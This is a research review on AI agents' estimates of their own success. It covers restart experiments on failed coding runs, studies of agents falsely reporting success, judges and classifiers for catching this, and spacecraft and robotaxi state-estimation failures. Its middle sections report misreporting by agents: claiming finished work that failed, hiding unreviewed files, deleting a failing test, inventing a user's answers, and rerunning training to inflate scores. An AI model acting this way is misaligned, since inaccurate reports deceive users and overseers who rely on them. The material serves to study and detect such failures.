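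To return to step t of a failed run, the researchers start a clean copy of the software environment and repeat the recorded commands. After each command, they check that the output and the changed files match the original, and they discard the run if anything differs. They discarded about a quarter of the runs, usually because a program printed random values. For the rest, they give the agent its history up to step t and let it continue with its remaining steps. The share of these continuations that pass the hidden tests estimates V(h_t). Repeating this at many steps produces a curve of the true value over the run.

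Each curve takes 331 continuations on average, even though the procedure concentrates them where the value drops sharply. It starts with eight continuations every five or ten steps. When it finds a sharp drop between two of these points, it tests the steps in between until it has narrowed the drop to a single step, if possible. It then runs up to 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop.

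The procedure also looks for the point of no return. Eight failed continuations are weak evidence of one, because an agent with a real chance of 10% would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. The researchers therefore calculate an upper confidence limit on the true value, using a formula known as the Wilson bound. If all n continuations fail, the one-sided 95% limit is

$$U = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z \approx 1.645$$

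With 8 failures out of 8, U is 0.25, so a chance of success as high as one in four is still plausible. With 24 out of 24, U is 0.10, which is below the chosen limit of 0.15, so the procedure certifies the step as lost. A single success among the 24 prevents this. The procedure still certified two of the runs as lost at step 0, before the agent had done anything, although the agent had solved each task at least twice in its eight original attempts.

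### Sudden and gradual losses

The researchers obtained 47 complete curves. They called a failure a *cliff* if one drop accounted for at least half of all the value lost, and an *erosion* otherwise. There were 17 cliffs and 30 erosions. The matplotlib run is a cliff. In one of the erosions, which involved the algebra library SymPy, the agent formed a wrong theory at step 7 about which function was producing an error. Its chance of success fell gradually over the next twenty steps while it pursued the theory, and the point of no return came at step 28.

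The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and the point of no return followed a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. At that step, the agent was usually reading a file. The change was in the agent's theory of the bug, so there was often no error message to react to.

This makes such losses hard to see from outside. Shen and colleagues showed the failed runs to four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, and asked each for the first mistake. Of the 188 answers, 7 named the step with the largest drop, and another 43 named a step after the certified point of no return. When the researchers ran continuations from before and after 95 of the steps the judges had picked, they found no drop at 64. The two GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 out of 10 runs that had succeeded.

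The figure of 7 in 188 makes the judges look worse than they were. The prompt asked for the earliest error, which may not be the step with the largest loss, and when the loss is gradual, no single step stands out. Even the full restart procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time in tests on simulated data with a known answer. A fairer measure is the share of the total loss that fell within one step of a judge's choice, which was 16% for the GPT-6 judges and 4% for a step picked at random. A human software engineer who labelled some of the same runs had similar trouble, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

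### What a well-timed restart gains

If continuing is nearly hopeless, the agent may do better to start again with the steps it has left. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run is worth clearly more than carrying on:

$$t_r = \min\{\,t : R(B - t) - V(h_t) \ge 0.10\,\}$$

B is the step limit, and R(B − t) is the chance that a fresh run succeeds within the remaining steps. They used the measured curves to calculate how different rules would have changed the agent's 44% chance of success on the affected tasks.

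| When to restart | Change in chance of success (points) |
|---|---|
| At the restart point | +13 |
| At the largest drop | +12 |
| At the certified point of no return | +9 |
| Always after step 10 | −7 |
| At the first mistake named by a judge | −8 to −3 |

Waiting for certainty delays the restart and leaves fewer steps for the new attempt. The judges' choices did harm mainly because they would also have restarted runs that were going well. The calculation favours the first three rules because it assumes that they never restart such runs.

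The researchers then ran 240 real restarts from the restart points of 30 failed runs. These restarts succeeded 39% of the time, less than the predicted 45% but well above the 26% for continuing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained only 5 points in the same calculation, since starting again helps little when an agent usually fails.

These gains show how much an agent could benefit from good information about true value, but the method is impractical because it takes hundreds of continuations to decide whether to restart once. The gains also apply only to tasks that the agent sometimes solves. A gain of 13 points on 21 of 150 tasks is less than 2 points overall if the other tasks stay the same. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) restarted a similar agent when a small trained monitor raised an alarm. Starting from scratch increased the success rate only from 66.6%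 to 66.8%, while letting the new attempt use the old one's code edits increased it to 71.8%.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have plotted a language-model agent's stated confidence and its measured true value on the same graph, which would show the agent's detection lag. The closest equivalent is the robot study that compared a trained failure classifier with the point of no return, but the classifier's output was not the robot policy's own report.

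Two studies examine related estimates in language models that answer questions, but neither follows an agent through a task it has failed. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) measures a model's chance of answering correctly from partial evidence by sampling many answers, and uses the result as a training target for stated confidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) asks other models to estimate how much each step of a written argument changes the chance of a correct answer, and compares their estimates with the results of repeatedly continuing the argument.

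Existing results suggest what such a graph might look like. Barkan and colleagues used the same benchmark as Shen and colleagues, and the Sonnet models' confidence kept rising slowly in the runs they failed. If those runs were lost as early as Qwen's, confidence was still rising long after that point, and the lag would be infinite for many thresholds. But the two studies used different models and step limits, and Shen and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that their agent solved only some of the time.

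The missing measurement should be easy to make. Shen and colleagues have already released their curves, which took more than 15,000 continuations to produce, so researchers would only need to show Qwen3.6-27B its own recorded history at each step and ask for its chance of success.

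## How often do agents report success after failing?

Most language-model agents report without prompting that they have finished, but they state their confidence only when asked. People act on these completion reports, for example when a customer stops chasing a refund or a developer merges a change. A *false success* is a run in which the agent reports completion while the state of the environment shows failure. If the report reflects the agent's own estimate of success, that estimate was still high when the run ended, so the detection lag is infinite.

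Agents that falsely report success sometimes, but not always, believe they succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a contributor's pull request, a proposed change to a shared project. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed.

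In other runs, the agent never made the check its report implies. Another agent in the same study ran a tool that checks code for errors, but kept only the line of output with the number of files checked. The tool prints that line even when it finds errors. The agent then reported "All clean," but a later check found an error.

In some runs, the agent's own reasoning also contradicts its report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to convert a set of tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests. The report was wrong, but the agent's estimate of its own success may have been right, so a monitor that could read the estimate directly might have caught the problem. That monitor would not have caught an agent that wrongly believed it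 had succeeded.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found the same mismatch in research. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method for training language models. Both made little progress and began repeating nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Both models noted in their transcripts that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the gain from a published human method.

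Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Results from two models on one task also can't show how common it is. Larger studies measure rates, but most compare an agent's report with a record of what happened, so they count mistaken, unchecked and knowingly false reports together.

### Refunds that never happened

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and could look up and change records. A conversation counted as a success only if the records ended in the correct state, and 1,730 failed.

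Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. One list of phrases indicated a claim of success (e.g. "successfully", "has been processed"), and another indicated an admission of failure (e.g. "I cannot", "transferred to a human"). A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure. The rest were ambiguous. The labels matched a manual check for 91.5% of 200 classified messages.

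| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the state independently and tell the agent if the phone still didn't work, making it harder for the agent to maintain a false claim of success. This could explain telecom's low rate of false successes even if the agents were no better at judging their own work there. But the evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes, and Advani presents this explanation as a hypothesis.

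The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Before making its false claims, the Qwen model reasoned at length about why its action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Its estimate of its own success seems to have been wrong in those runs, so reading its reasoning would not have exposed the failure.

Advani also examined a benchmark of everyday apps called AppWorld, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the analysis doesn't rely on the wording of a message. Agents recorded "success" in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. These agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The 76% also excludes two agent designs that always recorded "success"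 when they finished.

### How far to trust a claim of success

A person who receives a report of success needs to know how likely it is to be false. That depends on how often the agent fails as well as how often it claims success after failing. Let f be the share of runs that fail, c_F the share of failed runs that end in a claim of success, and c_S the share of successful runs that do. Then

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{claimed success}) = \frac{f\,c_F}{f\,c_F + (1-f)\,c_S}$$

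In the airline tasks, agents failed 22% of the time (f = 0.22) and claimed success in 45% of their failed runs (c_F = 0.45). If they also claimed success in every successful run, about 11% of their success claims were false. People most need reliable reports on harder tasks, where agents fail more often. If the same agents failed 70% of the time and c_F stayed the same, about 51% of their success claims would be false.

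In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten simulated websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and tested eight models on 149 tasks. They made the tasks harder by changing how the sites responded. In one version, some buttons that had needed a single click needed a double click, with no notice of the change on the page. A single click only selected the item.

Human testers completed every task and needed less than one extra step on average. On average, the share of checkpoints the models passed fell from about 54% on the normal sites to 26%, but their claims of success fell much less. At worst, the agents claimed 5.3 successes for every real one, so at least 81% of those claims were false. Part of the rise in this ratio comes from the fall in real successes.

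The agents had evidence of the problem as soon as a click failed to open anything. In 96% of runs on the altered sites, they repeated exactly the same action at least once, and in one run 92 times in a row. They also repeated actions in 58% of runs on the normal sites, but in much shorter sequences overall. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

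### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on reviewing documents and code. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, such as checking a set of mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. All the files in a task fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

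The researchers compared each agent's final report with a log of what it had read. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have covered every file | 409 | 53% |
| Didn't disclose the gap | 213 | 28% |
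| Admitted that some files were missing | 152 | 20% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. They made up 80% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In a separate experiment, the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This made complete reviews more common, but 83–100% of the incomplete ones were misleading, depending on the model.

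The researchers had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed complete coverage missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 77%, but readers could tell from their reports that more checking was needed.

These results don't show whether the models knew that their reports were false. An agent's action log shows which files it opened, but the agent may not check the log when it writes its report. Smyth and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training may reward reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the final message can't tell whether the agent finished the review.

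The 68% figure applies to demanding reviews. The researchers used large collections of files and spread the evidence for each defect across several of them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably lead agents to overclaim. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Reports from real coding sessions

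Real work includes many short tasks that an agent can finish. Transluce, the research organisation behind Zhang's example, studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and the rest came from its own staff.

The study used Claude Opus 5 to judge which sessions involved *overselling*, meaning that the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete, or better verified, than the evidence in the transcript supported. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. Severe cases made up 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions.

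A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into production. A second model argued against each severe verdict before it became final, so the rates of severe cases are probably conservative. The overall rates, by contrast, include false claims that the agent corrected later in the conversation.

Yang and colleagues found a similar overall rate when they checked 435 reports from SWE-chat by hand against the agents' records. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 37% of the reports. The two studies used different definitions, but their similar rates make it less likely that the Transluce figure is just an artefact of using a model as the judge. Both studies share the limits of SWE-chat, however. Over three quarters of the sessions that Transluce checked for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer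 models have since replaced.

### Why 80% and 2% can both be correct

The 80% from OverclaimBench and the 2% from real sessions look contradictory, but they measure different things.

| What the study counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues: misleading reports | Incomplete reviews | 80% |
| Smyth and colleagues: misleading reports | All reviews | 55% |
| Smyth and colleagues: explicit false claims of full coverage | All reviews | 36% |
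| Yang and colleagues: any false or unsupported claim | SWE-chat reports | 37% |
| Transluce: any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 35% |
| Transluce: severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The 80% excludes reviews in which the agent covered all the files. Including them lowers the rate to 55%, and leaving out reports that merely didn't mention a gap lowers it to 36%. That is close to the overall rates in real sessions, but partly by luck, because the tasks and claims were so different.

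Most of the remaining difference is in severity. In one mild case, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. The user could easily check the menu, so they had little need to rely on the claim. Some of OverclaimBench's false reports might still count as severe under Transluce's rules, which treat accounts of work that never took place as severe. OverclaimBench's long reviews may also give agents more reason to cut corners than an ordinary coding session does.

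### Judges that trust confident language

A company could have a second model read each conversation and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five judges on 295 of the customer-service runs. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent never had, did not help.

Confident wording influenced the judges. Three of them rated a run's likelihood of being complete 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent closed with a confident message than when it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome. Sonnet's best score came when Advani removed the closing message, and four of the five judges improved without it. But the gains were small, so the wording of that message can't be the judges' only problem.

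Simple text classifiers did much better than the judges. They learn which words and pairs of words tend to appear in false successes, and they reached AUROCs of about 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't trained on. If people could review only 10% of runs, one of these classifiers would flag 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms.

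The comparison favours the classifiers because they learned from labelled examples and the judges had none. The classifiers also rely on vocabulary specific to one business. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.7. Rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases.

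A newer model did well when it had a narrower question and the agent's full record. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check each claim in a coding agent's report against the record of the agent's work, using a list of common errors. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and it was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. When given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60% and was right about 79% of the claims it flagged.

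In the BOBA test of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than chance at deciding whether to accept whole pieces of work. Checking a claim against a record may be easier because the record already contains the evidence. Yang and colleagues scored only claims that human annotators could settle from the record, so their test doesn't show how well the method would detect a failure that the record doesn't reveal.

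### When could the agent have known?

Since that checker saw only what happened before each report, the evidence against many false claims was available before the agent made them. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy." The result it relied on showed a healthy service but listed an older version of the code, which was still running. The new version had not started.

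Transluce describes a session in which an agent was supposed to interview a user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with no answer. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen a particular option. It saved about a dozen invented decisions to the project and presented them to the user, who asked where the answers had come from.

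The first empty reply was enough to show that something was wrong. A monitor looking for doubt in the agent's reasoning would have found none, because the reasoning contained the same invented answers as the report. A simple rule that stopped the agent after an empty reply would have worked better. The user noticed, and the agent's changes could be undone.

Sometimes an agent has to check further to find out that it failed. In a third case, from Yang and colleagues, a user reported that a database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and said this would ensure the tables existed. However, an existing routine treated every command as a comment and discarded it. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent could have discovered the problem by restarting the server itself or by reading the routine more closely, as it did once the user complained.

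Yang and colleagues measured how long it took to sort out 286 such problems after users had challenged the agent. The median case took about six minutes of recorded agent time, and one in ten took more than 32 minutes. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and checking. They also cover only false reports that somebody noticed, so they don't measure the damage from the rest.

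## What happened when spacecraft and cars trusted a wrong estimate of their own state?

When a coding agent reports a failed task as done, its own log often contains evidence that the task failed. Similarly, spacecraft and driverless cars have had accidents in which a working sensor contradicted the estimate the software acted on. Investigators have reconstructed some of these accidents to the second.

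Most of the estimates in this section come from equations that engineers wrote and limits they chose, not from learning. A lander's navigation system estimates its position rather than its chance of success, but the software uses that estimate to decide how far the landing has progressed. An estimated altitude of zero is in effect a report that the landing is complete, which is false if the lander is still high above the ground. Many navigation systems also estimate the likely size of their own error, which is their nearest equivalent to a stated confidence.

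### How a Kalman filter weighs a measurement

The standard method for estimating a vehicle's state is the *Kalman filter*, which NASA has used on spacecraft since the 1960s. It repeatedly predicts the state and then corrects the prediction with a measurement.

Suppose a filter tracks a lander's altitude. It predicts the next altitude, x⁻, from its last estimate and the lander's motion. It also calculates a variance P for the prediction, which is the average squared error it should expect. An altimeter then gives a reading z, whose errors have variance R. The new estimate lies between the two:

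$$\hat x = x^- + K\,(z - x^-), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

If the altimeter is much more precise than the prediction, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading. If the prediction is much more precise, the estimate barely moves. The correction reduces the variance to (1 − K)P. The next prediction increases the variance again by an amount Q, called *process noise*, to allow for disturbances the equations leave out.

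Let P and R both be 1 square metre. If the filter predicts 100 metres and the altimeter reads 102, then K is 0.5, the new estimate is 101 metres and its variance is 0.5. Adding a Q of 0.5 brings the variance back to 1 before the next reading.

This filter calculates the variance, its estimate of its likely error, from P, Q and R alone. The altimeter reading z isn't in the formula, so the variance is the same whether or not z matches the filter's prediction. If the engineers' assumptions are wrong, the variance will be wrong too. In a foreword to the NASA handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), Robert Bishop calls it critically important that a filter's estimate of its own error match its actual error. He warns that engineers who don't analyze this before a mission may trust the filter too much during it.

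### How a filter can reject every correct reading

Sensors sometimes produce wild readings, so many filters test each one before using it. If everything works as modelled, the gap between reading and prediction has a variance of P + R. A *three-sigma gate* rejects a reading when

$$|z - x^-| > 3\sqrt{P+R}$$

With both variances at 1, the limit is 3√2, or about 4.2 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gate discards only about 0.3% of good readings. It also protects the lander from an altimeter that suddenly reads 3,000 metres too high.

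But the gap between the reading and the estimate is just as large when the altimeter is right and the filter is wrong by 3,000 metres. The gate then rejects the correct readings, and the estimate stays wrong. With each rejection, the estimate's variance grows by Q with no correction to reduce it, so the gate widens, but very slowly.

| Readings rejected so far | Standard error the filter reports | Largest gap it accepts | True error |
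|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 4.2 m | 3,000 m |
| 100 | 7 m | 22 m | 3,000 m |
| 10,000 | 71 m | 212 m | 3,000 m |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000 m | 3,000 m | 3,000 m |

At ten readings a second, the gate would take more than two days to accept a correct reading. A real filter also tracks velocity, and uncertainty about velocity makes the variance grow faster, but a landing may last only minutes.

A filter *diverges* when its true error grows far beyond the error it reports. The classical analysis, *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971), shows that the mean squared error can grow without limit under certain conditions. Assuming more process noise prevents divergence in some cases but not others. The paper also gives an example from orbital navigation in which numerical inaccuracy causes divergence, so a gate is only one of several possible causes.

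The NASA handbook recommends three features that would help a filter in this state. Operators should be able to override the rejection test and to reset the variance without changing the estimate. The spacecraft should also keep a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered. In the example, resetting the standard error to 2,000 metres would widen the gate to 6,000 metres and raise K very close to 1, so the next reading would remove nearly all of the error. A person or a separate rule must first detect that the filter is wrong, because the filter's own variance does not reveal the error.

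### Hakuto-R stops 5 kilometres above the Moon

On 26 April 2023, a lander from the Japanese company ispace's Hakuto-R programme began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon. It slowed as planned to less than 1 metre per second, in a vertical position, but when its estimated altitude reached zero, it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface.

ispace (2023) reported a month later that the trouble began when the lander crossed the rim of a crater. The ground fell away by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The gap between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the software allowed, so it classified the reading as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on. The sensor was a laser rangefinder, according to SpaceNews. ispace had included the rule to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed. In its account, ispace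 doesn't say whether the software used a Kalman filter, but the rule had the same effect as the gate in the example.

After the scheduled landing time, the lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then apparently fell. Descending 5 kilometres at 1 metre per second would have taken 83 minutes, longer than the descent had taken up to that point.

With this software, the landing was probably lost at the crater rim, because the lander ignored every later reading that could have corrected its altitude. Different software, or a person able to restore the rangefinder data, could have saved it while enough fuel remained to land safely. ispace does not say when too little fuel was left, but it was probably well before the tanks were empty, since the lander still had to control a 5-kilometre descent.

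The company had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the planners had come to see the Atlas crater as a more interesting destination. The company's simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route, so its designers had not prepared the rejection rule for that terrain.

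ispace said that it would revise the software and simulate more conditions for its next two missions. Its second lander, Resilience, probably crashed too, on 5 June 2025. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that the company's investigators found problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor. If that sensor failed to give usable readings in time, a better rule for accepting them could not have saved the landing.

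### Schiaparelli calculates that it is underground

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. Its software detected a conflict between a working radar and a wrong estimate of the lander's own state. The software kept using the radar, but the lander still crashed.

The Schiaparelli lander measured its rotation and acceleration with a single unit, and its software tracked orientation by adding up the measured rotation. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the European Space Agency's inquiry report, traces the crash to the moments after the parachute opened. The lander swung so fast that the rotation sensor reached the top of its range and raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed the lander was rotating constantly at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The estimated orientation was therefore wrong by about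 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

The engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. Nobody had recorded the flag's actual duration when accepting the sensor, or tested the sensor beyond its range after delivery. Simulations before the flight had shown that rotation rates above 150 degrees per second were possible. At 150 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds of rotation adds only about 2 degrees, while reaching 165 degrees takes 1.1 seconds.

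The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally under its parachute. Its radar then gave correct distances to the ground. To turn a distance r into an altitude h, the software used the estimated angle θ between the radar beam and the vertical:

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

The angle θ should be 0 for a beam pointing straight down. An error of 165 degrees makes the cosine −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres gives an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

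| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The lander deploys its parachute, and the orientation error builds up soon afterwards |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar, although the two sources have disagreed for more than 5 seconds |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and back cover |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 kilometres above the ground |
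| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The software checked whether the radar and the navigation estimate agreed. Its designers had considered only a faulty radar as a cause of disagreement. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so after five seconds of failed checks the software used the radar data anyway. It combined the radar's correct distance with the wrong orientation, without testing whether the orientation was wrong.

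A negative altitude satisfied the rule for releasing the parachute. The thrusters then stopped after 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The rule for switching them off used an estimate of the lander's energy, which for each kilogram is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + gh$$

where v is the vertical speed and g is gravity. The large negative altitude outweighed the energy of motion, so the total was immediately below the limit. As the lander fell, it activated the systems meant for use on the ground and sent back one packet of data from its surface instruments.

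With this software, the lander was almost certain to crash once the orientation error had formed. But the inquiry board believed that it could potentially still have landed with the same equipment, because different software could have used the radar to work out which way was down. A landing remained possible until about when the lander released its parachute, almost a minute and a half after the error formed. As with the coding agent and the matplotlib bug, a better agent could still have succeeded long after this one was almost certain to fail.

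The board recommended checks to reject a negative altitude, or a jump from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. It also asked for backup landing modes, and for the next ExoMars lander to make full use of its two rotation sensors. The board wrote that the project teams' own plans largely matched its recommendations.

It added that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, and that the other root causes would then probably never have been discovered. A successful landing would have shown little about whether the software could handle a wrong estimate.

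### Which side of a disagreement is wrong?

Hakuto-R's software blocked a correct sensor, and Schiaparelli's combined correct sensor readings with a wrong estimate of the lander's orientation. Both programs treated the disagreement between sensor and estimate as a sensor fault. A large disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Software needs to reject some readings to protect a lander from broken sensors, but if it rejects every surprising one, errors in its estimate go uncorrected.

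Schiaparelli's radar data could have shown that the lander's estimate of its orientation was wrong. The radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the lander had been pointing the way the software calculated.

A learned critic can also output a high value even when its input contains evidence of failure, but that error is harder to fix. Investigators could trace each landing failure to particular rules and add a limit from physics, such as a ban on negative altitudes. A critic that outputs 0.9 for a lost state breaks no such limit, and the error is usually spread over many weights. The landing failures show that a system can act on a wrong estimate when a correct signal is available, and that a check can fail to help if its designers considered only one explanation. They can't show how often learned value functions make such errors or how long the errors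 last.

Two crashes also don't show how often engineered estimates fail. A lander that detects a wrong orientation and recovers is unlikely to get a public inquiry, and detailed accounts of such successes from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Carpenter and D'Souza write that NASA has used Kalman filters on dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era, well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions and many robotic ones, and that no failure has ever been attributed to the filter. Engineers can evidently keep such estimates reliable in difficult conditions through careful design and analysis.

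### A robotaxi misreads a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour and stopped with her underneath. It then moved off and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) released an analysis of the accident by the engineering firm Exponent and a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two reports.

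| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and its software records a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its traction control responds to a slipping wheel |
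| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car's software chose its response based on where the car had been hit, or what it had hit, and how severe the collision was. It located the impact from the object's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of the front. A side collision called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but because of a map error, the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

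Several signals conflicted with this reading of the accident. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes had also responded when the front wheel ran over her. Koopman argues that the recent disappearance of a tracked pedestrian should itself have kept the car from moving without human approval.

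A signal from the wheels finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel's rotation stopped matching that of the others. The software monitored the car for malfunctions, and this mismatch triggered a degraded state that required a stop. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

The car's self-diagnosis partly worked. The software never recognized that a person was under the car, but it did detect that the car was no longer moving properly, which limited the harm but didn't prevent it. The check triggered four seconds after the car started moving again, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the state the car entered was designed to slow it gradually.

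The car could have avoided dragging the pedestrian until it moved off at 1.83 seconds, and it might have reduced the worst effects after that. The first collision was much harder to avoid. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided it by braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane. The calculation allowed for the delay in the brakes but not for the software's reaction time. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision.

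At 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, but didn't account for what would happen if they hit each other. These predictions came from a deep-learning model, so the accident involved learned estimates as well as engineered rules. But the decision to pull over was a designed response to an impact whose location the system had misjudged, and Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

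Human supervision did not prevent the dragging either. The car paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote assistants connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One reported seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

Cruise paused driving across its US fleet, updated the software, recalled the software on 950 vehicles and created the post of chief safety officer. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's closing note on its investigation, Cruise said that a car with the update would have remained stationary after this collision. By the time the regulator closed the case in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and had no automated driving systems running on public roads.

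## Can an estimate be trained to fall in time?

After each of these accidents, engineers could write a rule for the failure they had just seen. An estimate trained on examples of failure has a similar limit, because it may learn to fall only for failures like those in the data. For example, the CureWM repair often made the model worse at judging tilted wrists when its data didn't include them. Most other methods have been tested on easier cases, such as new tasks with familiar failures.

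### A second network that predicts danger

Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, further training gives it almost no new examples of one. Its value estimates for dangerous states can then drift upwards until it repeats the mistake. To address this, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, kept the usual value function and added a second network to predict catastrophes, a method they called *intrinsic fear*.

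The method needs a detector that recognizes a catastrophe after it happens, such as an impact sensor on a car. The algorithm labels the last k states before each catastrophe as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The second network, d, learns to tell them apart, and its output lowers the Q-learning target:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda\, d(s')$$

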